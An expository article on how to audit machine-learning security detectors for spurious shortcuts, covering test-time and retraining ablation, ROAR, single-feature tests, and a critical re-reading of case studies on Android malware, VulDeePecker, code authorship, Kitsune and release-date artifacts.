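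Ablation drops therefore lack the sum property, so an auditor can't add up the drops for six timestamp columns to find how much the detector relies on them together. The total can be too high or too low. For example, if a detector can recognise the attacking machine from either of two addresses, removing one may cause no drop in performance, while removing both causes a total loss. Auditors need to group features that may carry the same artifact and remove them together.

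A drop in score can also leave every verdict unchanged. Setting the duration to 0 takes 3 points from every long attack in the laboratory data, but all attacks still score 3 and all benign flows score 0, so the detector's accuracy stays at 100%.

### Choosing a performance measure

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect when attacks are rare. About 2.3% of the flows in CTU-13 are malicious, so a detector that never raises an alarm is 97.7% accurate. Removing a feature that all detection depends on might therefore lower accuracy by only two percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious flows the detector catches and the share of benign flows it lets pass, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores 50%.

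Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead of a difference:

MR = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss with the feature intact)

A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature for its accuracy, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The ratio can make small changes look large in a very accurate detector. An increase in the error rate from 0.1% to 1% gives a ratio of 10, while an increase from 10% to 19% gives a ratio of only 1.9, although it adds ten times as many errors. The ratio is undefined for the port-and-duration detector because its original error rate is zero. Reporting the loss before and after scrambling avoids these problems.

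### Retraining ablation

In retraining ablation the auditor deletes the feature from the training data as well and trains a new model with the same algorithm and settings. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the drop on a test set as

Δretrain(j) = (1/n) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ,₋ⱼ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where f₋ⱼ is the new model and xᵢ,₋ⱼ is flow i without feature j. Statisticians know this measure as LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, also give a version that removes a whole set of features at once.

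The two formulas differ only in which model makes the predictions after the feature is removed. Δtest describes the current detector, while Δretrain describes what the algorithm can still learn without the feature. In the laboratory data, a new model trained without the port has only the duration, which is uninformative, so it can do no better than 50%. If the data also had a substitute column, such as the MAC address in the earlier example, the new model could reach 100% again.

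Ablation by retraining requires a new model for each feature, which *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) calls a major practical limitation. A dataset with 81 features would need 81 new models, and 3,240 more to test every pair. Hooker and Mentch describe a variant in which the auditor permutes the feature's column in the training data and trains a new model on the result. This model has the same number of inputs as the original, which makes the two easier to compare statistically.

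The result of an ablation depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the data. When Nadeem and colleagues removed the source port and start time from CTU-13 and retrained, the balanced accuracy of a gradient-boosted tree model fell from 86.4% to 74.4%, and that of a small decision tree fell from 83.6% to 58.1%. A detector that never raises an alert scores 50%. The boosted model kept about two thirds of its margin over that baseline, while the small tree kept about a quarter. The boosted model evidently used information in the other ten features that the small tree mostly could not use.

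Small changes in accuracy after ablation may be noise. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) blanked or randomised individual packet fields in six collections of encrypted traffic. They describe these changes as part of preparing the input data, which suggests that they trained the classifiers on the changed packets. Blanking the addresses and ports lowered a neural network's accuracy at telling ten ransomware families apart from 39.1% to 28.7%. Randomising the server name, which identifies the site a client wants to reach, raised accuracy to 41.4%. Each test portion held about 500 flows, so the standard error of a single run is about two points. Even averaged over three runs, the 2.3-point rise could easily be chance, but the ten-point fall is much harder to explain that way.

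### Removing the top k features

Auditors also use ablation to check a ranking produced by attribution. They remove the highest-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, and plot performance against the number of features removed. They usually compare this curve with one for features removed in random order.

A steep early fall in accuracy means the ranking put features the detector uses at the top. In the laboratory data, ablating port first cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, while ablating duration first leaves it at 100% until port is ablated at the second step. A curve that starts flat and falls late suggests that the ranking is poor or that lower-ranked features can substitute for those at the top.

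El-Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this kind of check to a single number by replacing top-ranked features with each feature's mean and correlating the attributions with the effect of replacing them. For a neural network on four intrusion datasets, the average correlation was 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME, all in their standard versions. LIME would have been a much weaker guide for an auditor trying to find which features mattered to these detectors.

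But a steep curve doesn't show that the top features are spurious, because a detector that relied on excellent evidence of an attack would lose just as much performance when that evidence was removed.

### ROAR and the case for retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the test-time curve mixes two effects. Performance may fall because the removed features were informative, or because the model has never seen inputs with holes in them. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is meant to eliminate the second effect:

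1. Train a model and compute attributions for every training and test input.
2. In each input, replace the features with the highest attributions by an uninformative value. For images this was the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the changed training inputs and measure its accuracy on the changed test inputs.
4. Repeat for larger and larger fractions of features, with several training runs for each.

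One experiment replaced pixels at random in photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. The network was 76.68% accurate on the original photographs and 0.5% accurate when 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53% accuracy on them. The loss of information therefore explains at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

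A smaller experiment used 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They concluded that ablation without retraining had made a completely wrong ranking look good.

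That conclusion holds if the aim is to find features that carry information about the label, but the original model did use the 12 features. All 16 features share a noise term in the formula that generated the data, and a least-squares model gives the uninformative ones nonzero weights to cancel that noise. Removing them from the test data disrupts the cancellation, while a model retrained without them can cancel the noise with the remaining features. Test-time ablation therefore correctly identified the features the model used, even though retraining was right about which ones carry information about the label. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution for image classifiers, draws the same distinction between removal without retraining and ROAR.

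Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions, and that accuracy may not fall until ablation removes a whole set of redundant features. In their experiments, three common gradient-based methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) were no better than a random ordering at finding informative pixels.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) questions whether a good ROAR score reveals much about the model. It describes data with two random bits, where the label equals the first bit. One attribution method attributes the prediction to the first or second bit, depending on the model. Another ignores the model and always selects the first bit. The method that ignores the model gets the better ROAR score, because removing the first bit always destroys the information about the label.

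Song and colleagues also blurred the attributions of image classifiers. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area seems to explain much of this improvement. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. An audit of a raw-byte malware detector might show a similar effect, since removing a contiguous block of code may reduce accuracy more than removing the same number of scattered bytes.

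ROAR can also fail on tables of flow features because it removes different features from different inputs. With a zero reference, the port has the largest attribution in every laboratory attack and zero attribution in benign flows. Removing the port only where it has the largest attribution would set it to ½ in the attacks and leave it at 0 in benign flows. A new model trained on this data could then recognise attacks by the ½, and the auditor would see no drop in performance. Removing the same columns from every flow avoids this.

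### Training on the suspect feature alone

The reverse test keeps the suspect feature and removes everything else. The auditor trains a model on that one column and measures how much better it does than the best constant prediction:

Gain(j) = R(best constant) − R(fⱼ)

where R is the expected loss and fⱼ is the model trained on feature j alone. Ewald and colleagues call this "leave one covariate in". It is cheap, since a model with one input trains quickly. In the laboratory data, the port alone gives 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for a constant verdict, and the duration alone gives 50%.

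If the source port alone predicts the labels nearly as well as the full set of features, a learning algorithm could use it as an easy shortcut. This result is a useful warning for anyone about to train on the data, but it doesn't show that an existing detector relies on the port.

A low gain is weaker evidence, because some features are informative only in combination. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two random bits and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Either bit alone doesn't help predict the label, but the two together determine it. A single-feature test could likewise miss a shortcut that combines a port with a time of day.

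Auditors can also keep only a group of features and remove the rest. El-Mahmoud and colleagues retrained intrusion detectors on the columns that attribution ranked highest. When they used SHAP rankings from a neural network to remove 85.3% of the input columns, weighted F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by a median of 0.68 points. When they used integrated gradients to remove 90.5%, it fell by 0.89 points. The detectors needed only a small part of the input for nearly full performance on these benchmarks, which is a concern if those columns describe the laboratory rather than attacks.

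### Reading the two drops together

| Drop at test time | Drop after retraining | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The detector relies on the feature, and the algorithm could not replace it with the others |
| Large | Small | The detector relies on the feature, but other features can replace it; or the altered inputs caused much of the test-time drop |
| Small | Small | The detector does not need this feature on its own, and neither does a new model; a group of substitutes may still matter |
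| Small | Large | Probably a fault in the experiment, such as an unlucky training run or a replacement that left the information in place |

The last pattern is suspicious because, apart from noise and imperfect training, the retraining drop should not exceed the test-time drop. A detector with one feature fixed at a constant is itself a model that uses only the other features, so retraining without that feature should find a model at least as good.

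A shortcut audit needs the most care when ablating a feature lowers the detector's score a lot at test time but only a little after retraining. The retrained model may have found real evidence of attacks, or it may have found another trace of the same artifact. Its score is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to run attribution and ablation on the new model too.

A small drop in performance when a feature is ablated at test time shows only that the tested model relies little on that feature. Fisher and colleagues note that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type whose loss is close to that of a chosen model. For the source port, a low minimum would mean that an accurate detector can do without it, and a high maximum would mean that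 another accurate detector could rely on it heavily, even if the tested one does not. Computing this range is practical for linear models but remains an open problem for neural networks.

### Why a drop cannot identify a shortcut

Suppose that column p in the laboratory data had the same ones and zeros but recorded whether a flow contacted a server known to control infected machines. Every drop, curve and single-feature score would be the same, because ablation uses only the values and the labels. Ablation therefore can't show whether a feature is good evidence of an infection, like contact with such a server, or an accident of the laboratory, like the port range.

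*xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for these measures, also warns that an importance score does not imply that the feature causally affects the label. The score measures how much prediction relies on the feature under one particular way of removing it.

Wang and colleagues consider the server name a potentially valid signal for identifying which app produced some traffic, but a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware writers can change it to avoid detection. They treat a strong statistical link between a field and the label as necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut, and they rely on knowledge of the protocol to decide whether the field is one.

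When Nadeem and colleagues removed the source port and start time, their boosted model's performance fell by 12 points. They called this an improvement because they had already judged both features to be spurious. If removing the destination port instead had caused the same fall, they would have had grounds to call it a loss.

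## The worked examples of the 2022 pitfall survey

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 published security papers for ten common mistakes, one of which is letting a model rely on spurious correlations. They then reran published systems to see how much such mistakes can distort results. The systems covered Android malware detection, vulnerability discovery, code authorship and network intrusion detection. The survey's most detailed use of attribution and its only ablation are in vulnerability discovery and code authorship, although these areas lie outside malware and intrusion detection.

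### What the 20% figure measures

The 30 papers appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2011 and 2020, according to *Taking the Red Pill* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2023), a magazine version of the survey. Six papers are about malware detection and four about intrusion detection. The rest cover topics such as website fingerprinting, social network abuse and binary code analysis.

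Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently and then discussed it with a third, who could settle disputes. They looked only at the paper, its appendices and any published data or code. They rated each pitfall "present", "partly present", "not present" or "unclear from text", and when in doubt they decided in the paper's favour. Their agreement before these discussions was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

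The reviewers marked spurious correlations as present in six of the 30 papers (20%). They marked sampling bias, a common source of artifacts, as present in 60% and at least partly present in 90%.

The 20% could well be too low. Arp and colleagues report that it was often "unclear" whether a paper had spurious correlations when it made no attempt to explain its model's decisions. Researchers who never examined what their model had learned were therefore less likely to have their papers counted as affected.

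The figure is also imprecise. Arp and colleagues picked papers that use machine learning prominently, and they concede that the selection is not free from bias. Even in a random sample, six out of 30 would be compatible with a true share from about 8% to 39%. The survey is good evidence that the problem occurs in leading research, but not of how common it is.

Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers, and all accepted that their paper might suffer from at least one of the ten pitfalls. Their average agreement with the reviewers' findings was 63%, though this figure covers all ten pitfalls together.

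### Android malware and the market of origin

At the time of the survey, the public archive AndroZoo held more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. It records how many antivirus programs flag each app, and researchers often use this count to label apps as malware. Arp and colleagues found that an app drawn at random had about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play. Among apps labeled as malware using a threshold of ten detections, the chance of drawing one from a Chinese market was 70%. Careless sampling can therefore take benign apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

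To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets around the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina to one, and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. At least ten antivirus programs had flagged each malicious app. On each dataset they trained two linear support vector machines, which give each feature a single weight. One used DREBIN's yes-or-no app properties, and the other used the features of OPSEQS, a detector that uses sequences of instructions in an app's code.

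| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall (share of malware caught) | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With DREBIN's features, the detector missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps when the malware was Chinese and 154 when it came from Google Play. The precision figures imply that false alarms also rose, from roughly 32 to 64 per 10,000 benign apps. Accuracy hardly changed because ten of every 11 apps were benign.

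The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that pointed most strongly towards "benign". Arp and colleagues took this as indicating that the classifier had learned to tell the markets apart instead of recognising malware. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) changed "indicating" to "suggesting" in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a condensed reissue of the survey. The weaker word is fairer because the experiment allows another explanation.

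#### Is Google Play malware simply harder to detect?

Malware that gets into Google Play may be better disguised than malware in other markets. If so, recall would fall when Google Play malware replaces malware from Chinese markets, even for a detector that uses no shortcut.

In an experiment in the survey's appendix, Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN on one market at a time, using 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps from each.

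| Market | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 0.914 | 0.846 |
| Anzhi | 0.881 | 0.801 |
| AppChina | 0.858 | 0.762 |

When the benign apps came from the same market as the malware, DREBIN caught less of the Chinese malware than of the Google Play malware. It reached a recall of 0.964 on Chinese malware only when all the benign apps came from a different store. The drop in the main experiment is therefore unlikely to be due only to Google Play malware being harder to detect, which supports the market explanation.

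It doesn't settle the question, because the single-market datasets also changed the benign apps. If benign apps in Chinese markets resemble malware more closely, for example because they ask for more permissions, the two are harder for any detector to tell apart there.

The experiments also don't show how much the detector relied on play.google.com, since Arp and colleagues did not ablate it. A direct test would add the address to the feature lists of the Chinese malware, without retraining the detector, and count how many of those apps it now classifies as benign.

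The address cannot be the whole explanation. Recall fell by 14.9 points with OPSEQS, whose instruction sequences contain no web addresses, compared with 11.8 points with DREBIN. If OPSEQS was also using the market of origin, it must have relied on other traces, such as code libraries that are popular in one market. DREBIN's features probably contain such traces too, so deleting the address and retraining might reduce recall very little even if the detector still depended on the market.

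Arp and colleagues also trained DREBIN on apps sampled from all of AndroZoo regardless of market. This gave the best F1 score, 0.885 against 0.879 for Google Play alone, which they call a clear sign of sampling bias. But a gap of 0.006 is weak evidence when results in the main experiment had a standard deviation of up to 3%.

### VulDeePecker and the meaning of its top tokens

VulDeePecker is a neural network that predicts whether a short piece of source code contains a vulnerability. Arp and colleagues tested it on 39,757 snippets that involve memory buffers, of which 10,444 (26%) were labeled vulnerable. In a typical vulnerability of this type, the program writes more data into a buffer than the buffer can hold.

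VulDeePecker processes a snippet as a sequence of tokens (names, numbers and symbols). Its preprocessing replaces variable names with generic tokens such as VAR0 and numbers with tokens such as INT0 and INT1. It also cuts off each snippet after 50 tokens.

Arp and colleagues explained the network's predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the tokens. They kept the ten most relevant tokens for each training snippet, then found which tokens appeared most often in these lists.

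| Token | Frequency in the top ten | Token | Frequency in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT1 | 70.8% | char | 38.8% |
| ( | 61.1% | ] | 32.1% |
| * | 47.2% | + | 31.1% |
| INT2 | 45.7% | VAR0 | 28.7% |
| INT0 | 38.8% | , | 26.0% |

The 2022 pitfall survey notes that brackets and commas are common in both vulnerable and safe code, and that the INT tokens often stand for buffer sizes. It therefore concludes that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts.

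These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often each token occurs. In a 50-token snippet with four opening brackets, as many as in the example Arp and colleagues print, ten tokens picked at random would include at least one opening bracket about 60% of the time. The 61.1% for opening brackets could therefore mean only that code contains many brackets. Dividing each count by the number expected from random picks would show which tokens appear more often than chance predicts.

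#### The buffer sizes

The buffer-size explanation began when Arp and colleagues read a random subset of snippets and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted buffer sizes across the dataset.

| Buffer size | Occurrences | Share in non-vulnerable snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
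| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

About 74% of all snippets are non-vulnerable, so a size that carried no information would appear in non-vulnerable snippets about 74% of the time. Size 3 almost exactly matches that rate. Size 100, by far the most common in the list, is slightly below it, which makes it weak evidence for a vulnerability. Sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 point strongly to safe code, but they occur only 242 times in total. Even if each occurrence were in a different snippet, they would affect 0.6% of the dataset, far too little to explain VulDeePecker's overall performance.

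The preprocessing is a bigger problem for this explanation. It replaces the numbers 32 and 1,024 with generic tokens before they reach VulDeePecker's network. A repeated number keeps its token within a snippet, so the network may be able to detect that two buffers have the same size, but not what that size is. It therefore can't have learned a rule like "buffers of size 32 are safe". Arp and colleagues themselves criticise the preprocessing for hiding buffer sizes.

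That criticism is a better reason to suspect a shortcut than either table. If the preprocessing removes the buffer size, or the 50-token limit cuts off the relevant line, the remaining code doesn't show whether the data fit into the buffer. A model that still classifies such snippets correctly must be using something else.

In the magazine version, Arp and colleagues retell the case as the story of a fictional company whose model relies on brackets and commas, and they leave out the buffer sizes.

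#### The linear comparison model

Arp and colleagues also trained two simpler alternatives on the same dataset. One was a linear support vector machine that received only the short token sequences in a snippet, without their positions. The other was a combination of standard models selected by the AutoSklearn software. AUC in the table is the probability that a model scores a random vulnerable snippet above a random safe one.

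| Model | Parameters | AUC | Vulnerable snippets caught at 2.9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 81.8% |
| Linear model, three-token sequences | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |
| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 0.982 | 89.4% |

At this false-alarm rate, VulDeePecker missed almost five times as many vulnerable snippets as the linear model. Evidently a model can score well on this dataset without following the program from one line to the next, which is the ability a sequence network is supposed to add.

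Arp and colleagues infer that VulDeePecker probably just combines special tokens too. This is plausible, but the linear model's score can't show how VulDeePecker itself works. A test-time ablation could, for example by shuffling the tokens in each test snippet. If VulDeePecker's performance stayed the same, the network would not be using token order.

### Word counts on other vulnerability datasets

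Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, took the comparison with a simple model further. They found 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from 2020 to 2024, and 88% of them treated the task as deciding whether a single function is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues doubted that anyone could decide this from the function alone. For example, a function that divides by one of its arguments is dangerous only if another part of the program can pass zero for that argument.

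Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, and two researchers spent more than 150 hours checking them. Only 151 of the 300 were the source of a real vulnerability, and the researchers needed information from outside the function to confirm each one. The team also checked 90 functions labeled secure, and for 82 of them could describe a program in which the function would be vulnerable.

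They then trained a gradient-boosted tree model only on how often each word occurs in a function. The last column below gives the F1 score of a detector that flags every function, calculated from the share of functions labeled vulnerable in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | Word counts only | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
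| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The BigVul result is strong evidence that a model can score well without any information about code structure. The F1 score on Devign is less impressive than it looks, because almost half the functions are labelled "vulnerable" and flagging every function would score slightly higher. Accuracy is more informative for Devign. Word counts reached 63%, compared with 68% for the best published method and 52% for always answering "secure". On DiverseVul, word counts achieved almost nothing, and Risse and colleagues suggest that the dataset may contain fewer features of this kind.

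A high word-count score doesn't always indicate a shortcut, because some words are legitimate warning signs, such as the name of a function that copies memory without checking its length. A detector can also legitimately estimate that a function is risky without the outside context needed to be certain.

The manual labels make this defence hard to sustain for BigVul. Of the 100 BigVul functions labeled vulnerable, 61 were not the source of a vulnerability. Most of these were labeled vulnerable because a security patch had changed them for some other reason, such as adding an argument to a function call. A perfect vulnerability detector would flag only the other 39, so its recall against the dataset's labels would be about 0.39 and its F1 score at most 0.56. The best published method scored 0.96, and a model using word counts scored 0.86. Both must be reproducing many of the wrong labels,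 so they are at least partly predicting something other than vulnerability. The sample is small, but even if the true share of correct labels were ten points higher, the maximum F1 score would rise only to about 0.66.

It is less clear what these models predict instead. They may recognise the kind of function that security patches tend to change. They may also have memorised some answers, since earlier researchers had found many duplicates in similar datasets. Risse and colleagues call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation, but acknowledge that they did not prove that published detectors rely on them. Their three datasets do not include the one on which Arp and colleagues tested VulDeePecker, so the results of Risse and colleagues make a shortcut there more plausible but do not confirm it.

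### Unused templates in code authorship

Programs that identify who wrote a piece of code look for personal habits in layout, naming and structure. Researchers often test them on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming competition. Everyone in it solves the same problems, so a model can't identify authors by the problem they worked on. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 files from the 2017 competition, written by 204 programmers who had each solved the same eight problems.

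Comparing each programmer's files for similarity showed that most participants paste the same personal template into every entry to save time. Much of the template goes unused in each entry. The template identifies its author almost like a signature, but programmers under no time pressure would have little reason to include one.

Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code and ran two published authorship methods, by Abuhamad and colleagues and by Caliskan and colleagues, under three conditions:

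1. Training and testing on the original files.
2. Training on the original files and testing on files without unused code.
3. Training and testing on files without unused code.

Deleting the unused code from only the test files lowered accuracy by 48% for both methods. After retraining, accuracy was 6% below the original for Abuhamad's method and 7% below for Caliskan's.

Comparing conditions 1 and 2 is a test-time ablation, and comparing 1 and 3 is a retraining ablation. Together they suggest, as Arp and colleagues also conclude, that the original models relied heavily on the unused code but that other features could largely replace it.

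Some of the 48% drop may occur because deleting code also shortens the files and changes the frequency of every remaining element. The stripped files are still ordinary programs, which should limit this effect. To estimate its size roughly, one could delete a similar amount of code that the programs do use and compare the two drops.

Arp and colleagues find the retraining result encouraging and say that the methods now select features that identify authors more reliably. The experiment only partly supports this, because a personal template can also contain code that the programmer does use, such as shortcuts for reading input, which the tool leaves in place. The retrained models may still recognise the template. Testing them on code that the same people wrote outside the competition would show how much of the remaining accuracy reflects general habits.

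### Kitsune and the Mirai recording

Kitsune is an intrusion detector for small devices. It computes 115 features for each network packet and feeds them to 12 autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. A final autoencoder combines their results. Because the networks train on normal traffic, they reproduce unusual traffic badly, and Kitsune treats a large error as a sign of an attack.

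Arp and colleagues examined a recording that Kitsune's developers had published. It covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine internet-connected devices, and simulates an infection with Mirai, a program that turns such devices into a botnet. A plot of packets over time revealed the attack immediately, because after 74 minutes the packet rate changed sharply and all the benign traffic seemed to stop. Arp and colleagues suspect that somebody merged separate recordings.

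They compared Kitsune with a boxplot rule, a standard way of finding outliers. The rule counts packets in a ten-second sliding window and raises an alarm when the count falls outside

Q₁ − 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts during a clean period. The packet count is its only feature.

| Detector | AUC | Attack packets caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 | Attack packets caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.000 |
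|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Boxplot rule | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The benign devices stopped sending traffic during the attack, which helps explain how such a crude rule could do this well. The rule labels every packet in a window the same way, so if the devices had kept sending normal traffic, it would have flagged those packets too and raised more false alarms.

A jump in packet rate can be fair evidence of an attack, because an infected device sends more traffic when it searches for new victims. The extreme size of the jump in this recording is an artifact. Arp and colleagues expect such an attack to make up only a tiny part of the traffic in a real network.

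The comparison also doesn't show that Kitsune relied on the packet rate. Kitsune may have responded to other changes that began at the same time, and Arp and colleagues did not examine which of its 115 features caused the alarms. They say only that it could be benefiting from spurious correlations, and they present the case mainly as an example of failing to compare against a simple method and of testing only in the laboratory. They don't claim that the boxplot rule would catch Mirai in practice or that Kitsune would miss other attacks. But a high score on this recording is weak evidence of a detector's quality, because a single threshold rule scores higher than Kitsune.

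### Which methods each case used

| Case | What Arp and colleagues examined in the data | Attribution | Ablation | Simple comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | Share of apps from each market | Strongest features for "benign" in a linear model | None; they changed the source of the malware | None |
| VulDeePecker | Snippets read by hand, then counts of buffer sizes | Layer-wise relevance propagation | None | Linear model and AutoSklearn |
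| Code authorship | Similarity of each programmer's files | None | Test-time and retraining | None |
| Kitsune | Packets over time | None | None | Boxplot rule |

None of the four cases combines attribution with ablation. Where attribution pointed to a feature, nobody removed it to see whether the detector needed it. The code authorship case has the strongest evidence that the trained models depended on an artifact, and the suspicion there came from comparing files, without attribution.

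Arp and colleagues recommend explanation methods for revealing spurious correlations, but their own examples also depended heavily on inspecting the data. In the Android case, attribution did help by identifying a specific feature that fits the suspected shortcut. In the VulDeePecker case, the ranking consisted mostly of punctuation and generic tokens, and connecting it to an artifact required a doubtful argument about buffer sizes.

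### Later pitfall surveys

The 2023 magazine version and the 2024 reissue repeat the original findings and add no experiments. Two later surveys examined other kinds of machine learning in security.

The more recent paper, *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026), covers systems that learn by acting in a simulated environment. It argues that their problems resemble the earlier pitfalls in spirit but have different causes, such as an unrealistic simulation rather than a badly assembled dataset. It therefore has little bearing on whether classifiers rely on spurious features.

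*Chasing Shadows* is closer to the original survey. Its 15 reviewers assessed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on large language models in security and software engineering, and two reviewers read each paper. They marked spurious correlations as present in four papers (5.6%), partly present in one and "likely present" in 17. Only two of these 22 papers discussed the issue.

The fall from 20% to 5.6% doesn't mean the problem has become rarer. The reviewers had a "likely present" label, which the 2022 survey lacked, for pitfalls they strongly suspected but had no explicit evidence of. Counting all three labels gives 31%, but most of that is based on suspicion. Reviewers also agreed only moderately on this pitfall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement.

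The reviewers' guidelines made the judgment harder because they listed large performance differences between models as a sign of spurious correlations. Such differences can occur simply because some models are better at the task. Two other checks in the guidelines are sensible ways to find a shortcut. Reviewers were supposed to look for any analysis of which features the model relies on, and to consider whether much simpler features could achieve the same performance.

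*Chasing Shadows* is also not fully independent of the earlier work. Arp, Quiring and Wressnegger worked on both surveys. Risse co-authored the later one, and its evidence that vulnerability detectors can score highly without the structure of the code comes from word-count experiments by Risse and colleagues. *Chasing Shadows* recommends attribution, ablation and changes to irrelevant parts of the input, but its four case studies test other pitfalls, such as leaked test data and code that exceeds the model's input limit.

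## Malware detectors: what attribution found in app features and raw bytes

The Android experiment in the 2022 pitfall survey changed the market that the malware came from. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) changed the malware's release date instead and used attribution to see how detectors exploited the difference in dates. They had good reason to suspect dates, because public malware collections are mostly not updated once published, while anyone can download current benign apps from Google Play. Liu and colleagues list six published detectors that combined older malware with newer benign apps, all with reported accuracy or F1 scores of at least 0.96.

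Studies with this aim are a minority. Nadeem and colleagues found that 22.3% of the security papers they reviewed used explanations to support people who build detectors, and 58% to support people who use them.

### Release dates in Android apps

Liu and colleagues collected 3,000 malicious apps for each year from 2010 to 2020, and benign apps from the same years, from the AndroZoo archive. They trained DREBIN's linear classifier on five combinations of these apps, each with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, and measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn.

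| Malware from | Benign apps from | DREBIN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

The third and fifth rows use malware from the same years. Replacing the old benign apps with new ones cut the error rate from about 4.7% to 0.7%.

The team also rebuilt two other detectors, both using 60 permissions and 94 API calls (calls to functions Android provides for apps). One was XMal, a neural network whose attention layer learns how much weight to give each input. The other was a group of standard models from earlier work by Fan and colleagues. With old malware and new benign apps, every accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for these detectors is above 98%.

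Liu and colleagues scored DREBIN's features by multiplying each feature's weight by its value. They used the attention weights for XMal and LIME for Fan's models. They averaged the scores over the test apps and counted how often each feature ranked among an app's ten most important. They then used Google's developer documentation to find features that Android had added, removed or deprecated during the period.

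| Feature | Change in Android | With new malware and old benign apps | With old malware and new benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's component for showing ads | Added 2013 | Malicious (0.59) | Benign (0.92) |
| Permission to read external storage | Added 2012 | Malicious (1.13) | Benign (0.54) |
| Call that returns the device's ID | Deprecated 2017 | Benign (0.05) | Malicious (0.44) |
| Apache code for sending web requests | Removed 2015 | Benign (0.10) | Malicious (0.38) |

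The table shows which class each feature supported and the feature's average importance for that class. When the two classes swapped dates, all four features switched to supporting the other class.

The device ID call would be the hardest of the four for an auditor to catch. DREBIN's feature set lists it as a suspicious call, and earlier studies had reported it as a key sign of malware, so an expert who saw it near the top of a ranking would probably have accepted it. Liu and colleagues found its dependence on dates only by comparing rankings from two datasets with opposite dates.

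The counts support the date explanation better for added features than for removed ones. With old malware and new benign apps, an added feature was in DREBIN's top ten for 90% of benign apps and 18% of malicious ones. When both classes covered all eleven years, the figures were 49% and 33%. Removed features were in the top ten for 84% of the old malware, but also for 83% of the malware in the dataset covering all years. For XMal and the models explained with LIME, they were in the top ten for 77% to 82% of apps in both classes.

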